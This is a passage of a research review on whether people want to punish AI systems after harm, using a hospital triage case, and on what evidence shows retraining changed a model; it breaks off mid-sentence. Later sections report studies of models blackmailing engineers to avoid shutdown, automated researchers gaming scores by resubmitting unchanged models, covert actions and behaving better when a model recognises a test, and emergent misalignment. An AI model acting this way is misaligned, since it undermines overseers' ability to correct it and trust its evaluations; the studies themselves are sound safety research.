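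The display of guilt made the robot seem more capable of feeling, thinking and planning. But Lee and colleagues don't directly compare the punishment people wanted for the remorseful robot with the punishment they wanted for the matter-of-fact one, so the study doesn't show whether a machine's apology makes people want less punishment.

In the laboratory, perceived mind had no detectable relation to blame or punishment. Lee and colleagues suggest that people who had just met the experimenters may have been more careful about social norms, such as not damaging someone else's property. Emotions seem to have mattered more. Participants who became angrier or more disgusted during the session wanted more punishment, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.40. Both are at least as strong as the correlation between punishment and any of the beliefs in the survey of 3,315 Americans. These are only correlations,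 but they fit the idea that a wish to punish machines has more to do with anger than with beliefs about what punishment is for.

### What counts as punishing a machine

In some questionnaires, researchers decide in advance what would count as punishing a machine. *Till I can get my satisfaction* describes how Waytz and colleagues measured blame after an accident with a self-driving car. Their measure included a question about what each party deserved, worded as "punished" for the engineer, "punished financially" for the company and "destroyed" for the car. The questionnaire thus treated destroying the car as the counterpart of punishing a person.

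People can want a car destroyed for reasons unrelated to blame. A driver might scrap a car with a cracked frame because it is dangerous, while someone furious with a self-driving car might want it kept intact for investigators. On this measure, the cautious driver would appear to blame the car more than the furious person. The wording also differs between the parties, so a gap between the car's score and the engineer's may come from the wording rather than from how people see machines and humans.

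*Till I can get my satisfaction* suggests that destroying a car feels more like punishment than deleting a copy of a program, and calls for experiments to test this intuition. It leaves open whether the public would regard deleting a system, or giving it different work, as punishment at all. Lima and colleagues similarly suspect that a "robot death penalty" would express condemnation better than "killing" a program without a body. Their participants wanted about the same punishment for robots and for programs without bodies, but they may have had different punishments in mind, such as physical destruction or a software update.

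"Punish" also has a technical sense. Developers say they penalise a model when they train it by giving wrong answers a lower score. A person who knows this could ask for a program to be "punished" and mean that the developer should retrain it, so a high punishment rating from that person would mean they want the program corrected.

A pollster could ask whether the hospital should stop using the triage program, whether the developer should delete it, or whether it deserves punishment. The widower might answer yes to the first two questions and no to the third. If the pollster asked only about deletion and reported the answer as a wish to punish, the widower would seem more vindictive than he is, but if the pollster asked only about punishment, he would seem content for the program to stay in use.

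A study that separated the wish to correct an AI system from the wish to punish it would name the remedies, explain what each does to the model, and ask participants to choose among them before saying which they regard as punishment. It would also have to account for safety concerns, because people may choose shutdown just to prevent another death. The researchers could tell all participants that independent tests had found the retrained program's rankings accurate. Participants who still chose deletion would either doubt the tests or want something other than correction, and a follow-up question could help determine which.

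## When a remedy feels just, and the part played by evidence of change

The punishment people ask for may not give them the satisfaction they expect. If the hospital deleted the triage program because the widower demanded it, he might still feel that nobody had answered for his wife's death. Psychologists call this kind of satisfaction "justice satisfaction" and have measured it mostly in people who punished other people. In those experiments, victims were most satisfied when the offender came to see that the act was wrong. Retraining changes an AI system too, so evidence of the change might persuade people that retraining is a just response. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

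### Why punishing a machine satisfies people less

*Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm, but Not of Experiencing Punishment* (Eng and Yam, 2026) reports a pilot, four main studies and a supplementary study. In the pilot, participants saw machines as capable of wrongdoing and punished them accordingly. In the first main study, people felt less justice satisfaction after punishing a machine than after punishing a human. The second and third studies replicated some of these findings. Eng and Yam conclude that punishing a machine does not consistently restore a sense of justice the way punishing a human does. Their abstract does not give the size of the difference or the number of participants.

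The fourth study tested two explanations, both of which predict that people will be disappointed. One is that punishment is a form of communication, and a machine cannot take in the message. The other is that punishment is retribution, and a machine cannot suffer what it is supposed to deserve. The two explanations imply different remedies. If the widower wants the program to register what it did, evidence that it now treats patients like his wife differently might partly satisfy him, but that evidence will not help if he wants the program to suffer. The abstract does not report which explanation the results supported better.

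Research on human offenders gives some support to the first explanation. Molnar and colleagues found very little evidence that people want merely to make a wrongdoer suffer. Participants who would otherwise have punished harshly were willing to punish less if they could tell the wrongdoer why, and a wish to improve the wrongdoer's future behaviour did not explain this. In the cognitive science paper *Punishment*, people expected a punishment that left the offender no worse off but carried a clear message to work as well as one that made the offender worse off. They also thought that how much an offender learns depends on how easy the punishment's message is to work out.

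Punishment meant to convey a message needs someone to receive it. *Robot Criminals*, a law journal article, argues for criminal liability only where a robot can make moral decisions, act on its reasons for them and communicate those reasons. Labelling such a robot a criminal could censure what it did and ease the emotional harm to its victims. The triage program falls well short of these conditions. A chatbot built on a language model comes closer, since it can discuss a death and offer reasons for what it did, although those may not be the reasons that produced its behaviour. Communicative punishment in the demanding sense also requires the wrongdoer to accept the message, and a chatbot's fluent conversation about a wrong does not show that it has done so.

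People who are dissatisfied after punishing a machine may also take out their aggression on innocent bystanders. In the hospital, the obvious target would be a nurse at the front desk who neither chose the program nor saw the woman's ranking. Eng and Yam explored this possibility in a supplementary study, but the abstract does not give the result, so the risk remains a hypothesis.

### The satisfaction gap

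*Till I can get my satisfaction* uses the term "satisfaction gap" for a legal response to AI harm that leaves victims and the public unsatisfied, whether the court punishes the AI or a human in its place. In a retribution gap, by contrast, nobody deserves the punishment people want. Suppose a court convicts the developer's chief engineer of gross negligence. There is no retribution gap, because the engineer deserved punishment and received it, but the widower might still feel that the system that ranked his wife too low had escaped punishment.

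The legal scholar Christina Mulligan, whom the paper cites, argues that victims cannot choose to be satisfied by punishing something other than the apparent cause of their suffering. That may be true of someone who sees the program as the cause. But in the triage experiment by Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, participants blamed the hospital and the developer more than the AI. Punishing the hospital might satisfy people who think like that, because they would see it as the main culprit.

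Punishing the AI could also leave a gap if the public does not recognise the penalty as punishment. The lawyer Gabriel Hallevy has proposed adapting human punishments to AI, as courts have done for corporations. Deletion would replace the death penalty, and work for the public good would replace community service. But in an experiment that *Till I can get my satisfaction* cites, people hesitated to switch off a social robot only if it objected and said that it was afraid of the dark. The triage program would not object, so people might not see shutting it down as punishment.

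A court would also have to decide what it was punishing. Forty-one hospitals run copies of the program, and by the time a trial begins, the developer may have replaced the version that ranked the woman. Withdrawing the program everywhere would avoid that difficulty, but *Till I can get my satisfaction* cites research showing that bad feeling lasts long after a harmful technology is gone.

Compensation might do more for victims than any remedy applied to the AI. In *Why we don't always punish*, Heffner and FeldmanHall (2019) found across five studies with 1,010 participants that after unfair treatment people preferred compensating the victim to punishing the offender. Once full compensation was available, punishment was no longer the favoured response. Participants also allocated more compensation to victims of more severe crimes. On this evidence, the developer might narrow the satisfaction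 gap by paying the family, whatever happened to the program. However, money can fully reverse an unfair split of money, but not a death.

### What satisfies the victims of human offenders

The main evidence that change matters comes from three studies by Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer (2014), in *Get the Message*. PsyPost's *Victims want to change, not just punish, offenders* (2014) describes one of them. Princeton undergraduates had two minutes to solve as many anagrams as they could, at ten cents each, and believed a human partner was doing the same. The partner always solved one fewer. Each then proposed how to split their joint earnings. Most participants suggested a nearly even split, while the partner claimed everything. The researchers averaged the two proposals, which would leave the partner with about three quarters of the money.

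Most participants then had the chance to reduce the partner's earnings. Some of those who did so heard nothing back. Others got a message in which the partner acknowledged the punishment and admitted being greedy, but saw nothing wrong with that. The rest got a message in which the partner admitted being greedy and now saw why it was wrong.

Only the third response made punishment satisfying. Participants who heard nothing, or heard from an unrepentant partner, were as dissatisfied as those who never had the chance to punish. The unrepentant partner understood that the lost bonus was a punishment, so in this experiment participants were satisfied only if the partner also agreed with the message behind it.

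The partner was a computer. The researchers had written the sentence that satisfied these students in advance, and it reflected no real change of attitude. The experiment therefore shows that a change need not be real to satisfy the victim, so a developer could satisfy the public with a false report that retraining had worked. It does not show that people find a machine's repentance satisfying, because the students thought they were dealing with a person. Funk herself said that when people perceive a change as authentic is an open question.

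It is also unclear whether the punishment mattered. The repentant partner had changed because of it, so the participants may have been pleased to have taught someone a lesson, or they may have cared only about the change. Hechler, Funk and Kessler (2023) point out that an offender's change may increase satisfaction independently of punishment. If it does, retraining could satisfy people even if nobody punishes the program. But if victims need to feel that they brought the change about, a software update will do little for them, especially if they first hear of it in a public announcement.

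In *Revenge enables reconciliation*, Fischer, Twardawski and colleagues compare the explanation based on change in the offender with another, that revenge restores the victim's sense of power. They summarise research published as *Victims need more than power* (2022), in which participants recalled getting back at someone who had treated them unfairly. Feeling stronger and seeing a moral change in the offender were both associated with greater satisfaction, but only seeing the moral change was associated with a willingness to reconcile.

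In other studies, participants imagined taking revenge and then read the offender's response. Some offenders wrote that they respected the victim and thought them competent, and some wrote that they understood why the act was wrong and would not do it again. Each message increased satisfaction and willingness to reconcile, and the message about moral change had the stronger effect. The *Supplemental Online Materials* to the article suggest that an offender's change does not work by making victims feel powerful. Without revenge, average empowerment was 2.89 when the offender had not changed and 2.96 when the offender had.

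The moral-change message contains two claims, that the offender understands the wrong and that the offender will not repeat it. Retraining can provide good grounds for believing that an AI system will not repeat a wrong, but none for believing that it understands the wrong, at least for a program that only ranks patients. The case for retraining as a satisfying remedy therefore depends heavily on how satisfied participants would have been with the second claim alone, which the results do not show because participants read both claims together.

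Research on sentencing also suggests that people like punishments that seem likely to teach the offender something. Columbia Business School reports thirteen studies of "creative punishments", which fit the offence. In one real case, a judge made a man who had not paid for a 30-mile taxi ride walk 30 miles. Participants considered such punishments more appropriate, less harsh and more likely to prevent future wrongdoing than jail or suspension. The effect seems to depend on a clear match between punishment and offence. Retraining the triage program on the records of patients it ranked too low would match its fault very closely. But the walk teaches the man the value of the ride, whereas retraining only changes the program's parameters. The studies also concerned low-level offences, which are much less serious than a death in a waiting room.

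### Promises, conduct and trust

People can trust someone again without feeling that justice has been done. A widower might accept that the retrained program is safe but remain as dissatisfied as before. Studies of trust are still useful because they compare what offenders say with what they do afterwards.

*I'm sorry, I've changed, I promise*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game that Michael Haselhuhn, Maurice Schweitzer and Alison Wood had volunteers play. Each volunteer had $6 to keep or give to a partner. If given away, the money tripled to $18, and the partner could keep it all or return $9. The partner, again a computer, kept everything a couple of times, then apologised and promised to be more trustworthy. The volunteer then had one last chance to hand over the money.

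In the study reported in *How Implicit Beliefs Influence Trust Recovery*, volunteers read an essay before playing a game. The essay argued either that people can become more ethical or that moral character is fixed. Trust returned mainly among those who had read that people can change. The paper describes trust returning after both an apology and trustworthy behaviour, so the result doesn't show that an apology alone is enough.

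For AI, this suggests that evidence of successful retraining will persuade only people who think a program can really change. Most people probably do, judging by Lima and colleagues' large US survey, but in that survey the belief was unrelated to how much punishment people wanted. Belief in change may therefore matter more for whether people would use the program again than for whether they think justice has been done.

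Earlier dishonesty makes trust much harder to restore. *Promises and Lies* (2006) reports a similar game in which partners kept all the money in the first two rounds and then behaved well. In total, 262 people took part, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication. Some partners had promised to return $12 before returning nothing. Later, some sent an apology, a promise to return $9 in every remaining round, or both.

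A consistent run of fair rounds restored trust when the partner had only been selfish, and a promise made the recovery faster. If the partner had also lied, trust never fully recovered, even with an apology, a promise and a run of fair rounds. If the triage program's developer had assured hospitals that it recognised heart attacks without chest pain, people would probably put less trust in the developer's later assurance that retraining had worked. The public would have more reason to want someone else to test the program.

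In *Walk the Talk*, Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues (2025) compared apology with reparation, meaning a concrete offer to make up for the harm, in three studies with 297 participants in total. In the first, 100 Americans each read 16 stories in which a powerful person, such as a politician or a chief executive, discriminated against someone of lower status. The powerful person then apologised, offered reparation, did both or did neither. Both apology and reparation improved ratings of the response, with effect sizes of 0.65 and 0.97 respectively.

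An apology and reparation together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. Based on the coefficients in Szanton and colleagues' study, an apology added about 1.3 points to the rating when there was no reparation, but only about 0.45 when there was. Reparation also made the original harm seem slightly less severe and less intentional, but an apology did not. Szanton and colleagues expected reparation to matter partly because the offender has to give something up, which onlookers take as a sign of sincerity.

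By that reasoning, a response that costs the developer more should be more convincing. For example, the developer could retrain the program and also pay doctors to review past patients whom the program had ranked too low. But reparation in these stories benefits the person harmed. Retraining benefits later patients, so the closest equivalent to reparation is again compensation for the family. Szanton and colleagues did not study offenders who offered only proof of reform. All their offenders were human, and the harms were moderate.

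### Whether a machine's apology counts as evidence

Developers can easily make an AI system say that it is sorry. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on such apologies and divides an apology into twelve components. These include regret, a resolve to prevent the offence from happening again (reform), and an offer to counteract the harm (repair). Following through on reform and repair is listed as a separate component, called demonstration. Only demonstration is evidence of change, because a system can express regret and promise reform while behaving as it did before.

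A person's apology is weak evidence that they have changed. It counts for something because the person who apologises is the one who will act next time, and because admitting guilt can put them at a disadvantage. Neither reason applies to the triage program. Its developer could add a message of regret to the screen without changing the model, and the next patient with an unusual heart attack would get the same low ranking. A language model is a less clear case because the same parameters produce its apologies and its other answers. But developers train such models to be polite, so a model might well apologise whether or not anything else about it had changed.

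An apology may still move people. Harland and colleagues cite early studies in which an apology helped repair trust in a machine, although the effects were mixed. In one, the apology made the system seem as likeable as before but only partly restored how intelligent it seemed, which is what a hospital would mainly care about. Szanton and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which six- and seven-year-olds accepted an apology from a robot more readily than one from a human, perhaps because the children thought humans apologise out of convention.

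If an apology satisfies people without being good evidence of change, a developer could leave the fault in place and still make the remedy feel just by putting the program back into service with a well-written statement of remorse. An experiment on evidence of change should therefore separate the system's own words from other people's findings about its behaviour.

### From human offenders to AI systems

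The claim that proof of change would make people see an AI's retraining as just is an inference from research on human offenders. One reason to accept it is the theory behind much work on AI apologies, that people unconsciously apply the same social rules to computers as to other people. If victims want a greedy partner to change, they may want a program to change too. People also judge machines largely by outcomes, as Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues found, and they can learn from a good test report what outcomes to expect. And if people find punishing a machine unsatisfying because it never receives their message, they might take a visible change in its behaviour as a sign that it did.

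There are also good reasons to doubt this. In the experiment by Funk and colleagues, the partner came to understand why being greedy was wrong. In retraining, engineers alter the program, but the program doesn't come to understand anything. People might therefore see retraining as a useful repair that has nothing to do with justice, just as they wouldn't feel that a new brake cable atones for a crash.

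Repentance also has to come from whoever did the wrong. A nurse who misjudges a patient and then completes a course is still the same person. If retraining changes a program thoroughly, the public may see the result as a new program and feel that the old one was never held to account. More striking evidence of change could strengthen this impression.

Evidence that an AI's values have changed might even increase blame, because saying that a program used to care too little about some patients implies that it cares about things. Joo found that people who saw more of a mind in an AI held it more responsible, and a report that describes a program as caring might have the same effect.

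Proof that the program has changed also does not affect the blame that falls on the hospital and the developer. The widower's loss of his wife is also far greater than that of the students in the anagram game, who had lost less than a dollar or two.

People will probably accept retraining more readily when there is convincing proof that it worked, if only because the proof makes the program seem safer. The proof is much less likely to satisfy them as fully as a human offender's change of heart would, because they also seem to want the offender to recognise the wrong.

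### An experiment on the triage case

An experiment could test the inference directly. Participants would read about the woman who died in the waiting room. In half the stories the triage program ranked her too low, and in the other half a nurse did. The hospital takes the program or nurse off duty. The developer then retrains the program, or the nurse takes a course. Finally, the hospital either returns the program or nurse to work or permanently removes them, by shutdown or dismissal. Retraining has to come first in every story because otherwise there would be no change to prove in the stories that end in shutdown or dismissal.

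The stories would also differ in the evidence of change. Some participants would learn only that the retraining took place. Others would read findings from the company that carried it out, and the rest would read the same findings, word for word, from an independent tester. The findings should cover more than the fatal case. One might be that, in several hundred unfamiliar cases, the program or nurse ranked patients by medical need even when another order would have shortened the queue. The study would not show whether anyone could obtain such evidence about a real system.

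Combining two kinds of offender, two outcomes and three levels of evidence gives twelve versions. Each participant would read one and say how far justice had been done and whether everyone got what they deserved. They would also answer separate questions about whether the program or nurse is now safe, whether the hospital is to blame, and whether the retrained program is still the same program. The answers would show whether the independent test made people feel safer without making the outcome feel more just.

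Funk and colleagues note an earlier study in which people wrongly predicted how satisfying they would find punishment. Their own participants predicted accurately once they knew whether the offender would acknowledge the punishment. The stories should therefore state clearly how the nurse responded and what the program can and cannot understand.

The number of participants depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose that the independent test raises satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations, which is a fairly small effect. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is really there. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve. The number of people needed in each of two groups is

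n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 174,

or about 175.

Testing whether evidence matters more for a nurse than for a program requires a larger sample. The researchers subtract the effect of evidence on judgements of the program from its effect on judgements of the nurse. This interaction contrast uses four group averages, each with its own random error, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. To detect a contrast of 0.3 standard deviations, the study needs about 350 people per group. With 175, it would miss a real contrast of that size about half the time.

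| Question | Groups | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an independent test make retraining the program feel more just, by 0.3? | 2 | 175 | 350 |
| Is the effect of the test 0.3 larger for the nurse than for the program? | 4 | 350 | 1,400 |
| Is it 0.15 larger for the nurse? | 4 | 1,400 | 5,600 |
| All twelve versions, with 350 people in each | 12 | 350 | 4,200 |

The third row matters because evidence could well have an effect for both the nurse and the program, but only half as strong for the program. If the effect were 0.3 for the nurse and 0.15 for the program, the contrast would be 0.15, and halving a contrast quadruples the number of people needed. A team with a limited budget could drop the shutdown versions and the company's claim, and assign all its participants to the four groups that address the main question.

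If the independent test raised satisfaction about equally for the nurse and the program, the research on human offenders would seem to apply to AI. If it raised satisfaction only for the nurse, that would suggest that people want a change of heart and do not accept a change of parameters as a substitute. If the company's claim raised satisfaction as much as the independent test did, the public could be satisfied without good evidence, and regulators would have a reason to insist on outside testing. The shutdown versions would show whether people think it unjust to shut down a program that has demonstrably improved.

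Participants who read about a stranger's death are not victims themselves, so a second experiment should have them suffer a small loss. Researchers could repeat the anagram game and truthfully tell half the participants that their greedy partner is a computer program. The researchers could keep the partner's responses the same and add one in which an independent tester confirms that the program's developers have retrained it to divide money fairly.

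## What can show that retraining has changed an AI system

In that experiment, the researchers would write the independent tester's findings into the story. A real tester would have to find out how retraining had changed a file of millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what those numbers mean just by reading them. The tester can give the retrained system new cases and watch what it does, look inside the model, or monitor the system in use. The amount of evidence needed depends on what the developer claims has changed.

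### How retraining works

The developer of the triage program first chooses perhaps 5,000 records of heart-attack patients, each paired with the urgency a cardiologist would have assigned. The program ranks a batch of these patients, and a training algorithm measures how far its rankings are from the cardiologist's. For each parameter, the algorithm works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and shifts the parameter a little that way. It repeats this thousands of times. If the program comes to treat nausea with back pain as a possible sign of a heart attack, it does so because of many small shifts in its parameters, not because anyone wrote that rule.

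Most of what a language model does has no single correct answer, so developers need other signals to train it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on a mixture of example answers to imitate and tasks that earn a reward. When a computer could not check a result, another model graded it against written criteria, or a reward model calibrated to human judgements scored it. The training principles often conflicted. For example, safety can conflict with following instructions.

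Retraining usually improves a system's behaviour on cases like the training examples, but may not improve it on other cases. If most of the corrected records came from women over 55, the program might move any older woman with nausea up the list but still leave a breathless diabetic man of 48 near the bottom. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in systems trained by reward, where even a correct reward can fail to produce the intended behaviour outside the training cases.

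*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from several companies, including Anthropic, sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. According to a shorter account from Anthropic, *Teaching Claude why*, the company's usual training had been enough for models that people mainly chatted with, but not for models that used tools. A scaled-down version of that training reduced a smaller model's harmful actions only slightly. Anthropic concluded that the reasons in the training examples mattered more than the actions.

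Retraining can also change behaviour unintentionally. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained the open model Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 pieces of correct medical advice, none of it harmful. The model's refusal rate on harmful requests then fell by 19 percentage points, though the size of the drop is uncertain because the test had only 35 questions. Developers also can't easily guess which values will change together. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examines how training a model on one value affects its alignment with others. It finds that the model's internal activity when it applies the values predicts these effects better than written descriptions of the values do.

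### Answers, habits and values

If the retrained program ranks the dead woman's record near the top, its answer in that case has changed. If it also ranks other heart-attack patients without chest pain high enough, its habit of ranking such patients too low has changed. Values are stable tendencies to prefer some outcomes to others, including in situations nobody has tested, and a program that only ranks patients probably doesn't have any.

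The question is more serious for a language model that can act. Suppose the hospital also has an AI assistant that orders medicines and once concealed an ordering mistake from the doctor on duty. After retraining, it reports the mistake when the developer replays the situation, and it may report ordering mistakes on other wards too. If its values have changed, it should also be honest in tasks that don't involve medicines, for instance by admitting to a doctor who is impatient for a discharge letter that the letter is incomplete.

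Testers observe only a model's answers and infer its habits from a sample of them. A claim about the model's values goes further, because it also covers situations unlike any in the sample. Asking the model whether it has changed doesn't settle the matter because, as Kaplan points out, its description of itself comes from the same parameters whose change is in question.

### Running the failed case again

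The family would probably expect the examiner to start with the woman's own record. If the retrained program still ranks her too low, the remedy has failed. A correct ranking is much weaker evidence that the retraining worked, because the developer may have included her record in it. The examiner can at least change her age to 58 or move the pain to her jaw, to see whether the program has only learned to rank this one record correctly.

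A language model can answer the same question differently each time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that queries a model nearly always refuses can still produce a harmful answer in a small share of repeated runs. One good answer from the ordering assistant is therefore weak evidence that retraining has changed its behavior, even in the original situation.

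### New cases, and how many

Testing an AI system on cases it was not trained on shows whether a habit has changed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this in a large study of retraining, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 to run automated researchers, which looked for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and revealing private information.

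Five automated researchers worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each training method they proposed was given about half an hour of computing time, and a separate program scored the result on three to five public tests. The automated researchers never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues kept one further test secret from them. On that test, the model trained with the leading method scored better than the untrained model for all ten failures. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all the simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure. But when the automated researchers could improve scores on only one test, the gains did not carry over to others. Gains will probably be just as narrow if a developer retrains a system against a single test or a single fatal case.

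Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. This comparison needs care because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The best of many noisy scores is partly luck. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the automated researcher had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. An examiner should therefore ask how many retrained versions the developer tried, and test the final one on new cases.

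Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is weaker evidence, because the same kind of simulated audit was used both to guide the training and to measure its success. The study also covered only failures that researchers already knew how to test for, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains would survive extensive later training on other tasks.

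Even a perfect score leaves room for failures. Suppose the triage program handles 1,000 new cases correctly. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^1000. At a failure rate of 0.3%, that chance is

(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05.

If an examiner sees no failures in 1,000 trials of a retrained system, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, because any higher rate would have given at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives this upper limit approximately. To get the expected number of failures in use, the examiner multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does for language models.

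| Independent trials, no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures at that rate in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | about 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.0003% | 3 |

The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives an upper limit of 0.00053% for models that made no mistakes in a million samples. This is slightly higher than the figure in the last row because it is for 99% confidence.

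The program would rank a million people in under six months if each of the forty-one hospitals saw 150 emergency patients a day. The examiner can learn more from 1,000 cases by choosing patients whom the program is likely to rank too low. Suppose one emergency patient in 200 has a heart attack without chest pain, or 5,000 in a million. If all 1,000 test cases are such patients and the program passes every one, the 0.3% limit applies to that group, and at most about 15 of the 5,000 would be ranked too low. The test would not show how well the program ranks patients with strokes or infections, whose rankings the retraining may have made worse.

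The arithmetic also depends on the cases being independent, and a thousand rewordings of eight patients' records are not. In Kaplan's data, the similarity between rewordings of one question made the variance of a comparison up to three times as large. At a factor of three, 1,000 test cases would be equivalent to only about 333 independent ones, and the limit would rise to roughly 0.9%. Kaplan also calculates that distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% requires about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

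Researchers have tried to estimate how often rare failures happen without running millions of cases. Jones and colleagues measure how likely each test query is to produce a failure and extrapolate from the worst ones. They used 900 queries to forecast the greatest risk from any of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a method that artificially raises the failure rate to show what the failures look like, then estimates how common they are in normal operation. The estimates followed actual counts down to a few failures in 100,000, but one version of the method was far off where few of the real failures had appeared among the artificially produced ones.

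### Measurements inside the model

As a model processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that accompany a trait, such as a malicious tone, and check whether training has strengthened or weakened those patterns.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after narrow training, such as on 6,000 examples of insecure code. One activation pattern, which they call a "toxic persona", separated all the malicious versions they examined from the harmless ones. Turning the pattern down made malicious answers rarer, so the pattern seems to be part of the cause. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues got similar results in four open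 models. Adjusting single patterns brought the rate of misaligned answers almost back to its original level.

Wang and colleagues then retrained the model that had learned from insecure code. After 120 examples of secure code, it gave malicious answers to their 44 test questions only 0.1% of the time. After the same amount of training on correct health advice instead, the rate was 0.5%. Both remedies had worked by this measure, but at the end of retraining, the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to their original levels. Wang and colleagues caution that light retraining may not reverse other kinds of misalignment.

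Internal measurements can also reveal a change before it appears in answers. The toxic persona pattern became stronger when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the behavioural tests still found no malicious answers. Kaplan found a larger discrepancy in Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that can answer directly or reason step by step first. He trained versions of it on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and asked each version 180 questions about whether it would take more resources or power than its task required. The table compares these versions with one trained only on correct advice.

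| Harmful share of the advice | Change in good answers, with reasoning | Change in good answers, without reasoning | Internal power-seeking measurement, % of its full shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, someone who tested the model only with reasoning would have noticed nothing. But operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, and that would have exposed the change. Kaplan made his models worse, whereas a remedy should make them better, so applying his result to remedies is an inference. Still, a retrained assistant could plausibly give good answers in one setting and its old answers in the other, so an examiner should test both.

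The internal measurement tracked the hidden change well, but it also responded to harmless training. Training on correct medical advice alone moved the measurement about twice as far as adding harmful advice afterward did, without making the model's answers less aligned. Two training runs on the same data differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits. An examiner can use such measurements to show that a model has changed, but needs a comparison model trained on harmless data to judge whether the change is the right one. Outside examiners usually cannot look inside a company's closed model.

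### The record in use

Before hospitals use a retrained program on real patients, its developers can estimate how it will behave by replaying past use. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply, has the new model write another, and counts the undesired replies. After release, it can count them again in real conversations to check the forecast. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch*, the company tried this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. For one of them, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they saw any data from real use. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time.

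The triage developer could do much the same with last year's patients, whose diagnoses the hospitals already know, and then follow new patients for several months. The follow-up has to compare the program's rankings with diagnoses, because death counts would be misleading. A nurse may save a patient whom the program ranked too low, and the count may miss a patient who goes home and dies there. Nurses will probably also check low-ranked patients more often after a widely reported death, so deaths could fall even if retraining had not improved the rankings.

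A good record applies only to the version of the system that produced it. Kaplan mentions a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. If the developer updates the triage program after the follow-up, the hospitals have to start counting again.

### When a model can recognise a test

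All this assumes that a system behaves the same way under test as in use. For the triage program the assumption is reasonable, since an examiner's patient record looks just like a nurse's. Language models, however, can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models judge whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test (413 did) or from real use (333 did). Depending on the model, a random test transcript was rated more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In each company's family, the newest model did best.

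Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test, and a model that recognises one may not behave differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, therefore treats recognition and behaviour as separate questions. In Kaplan's study, AI judges rated the questions as very test-like, but the change measured was no smaller on those that looked most like tests than on the others.

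*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) describes a retraining study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers taught two OpenAI models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information relevant to a task. Across 26 tests that differed from the training cases, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Further experiments indicated that this awareness made covert actions rarer, so the researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

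A model may therefore behave better in tests than in use, and examiners cannot always tell how much better. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested. Examiners can reduce the problem by taking test cases from real use and comparing the results with how the model later behaves in use. They can also check whether retraining made the model better at spotting tests. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that had this effect.

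### What an examiner could tell the public

For the triage program, an examiner who had done this work could honestly publish something like the following:

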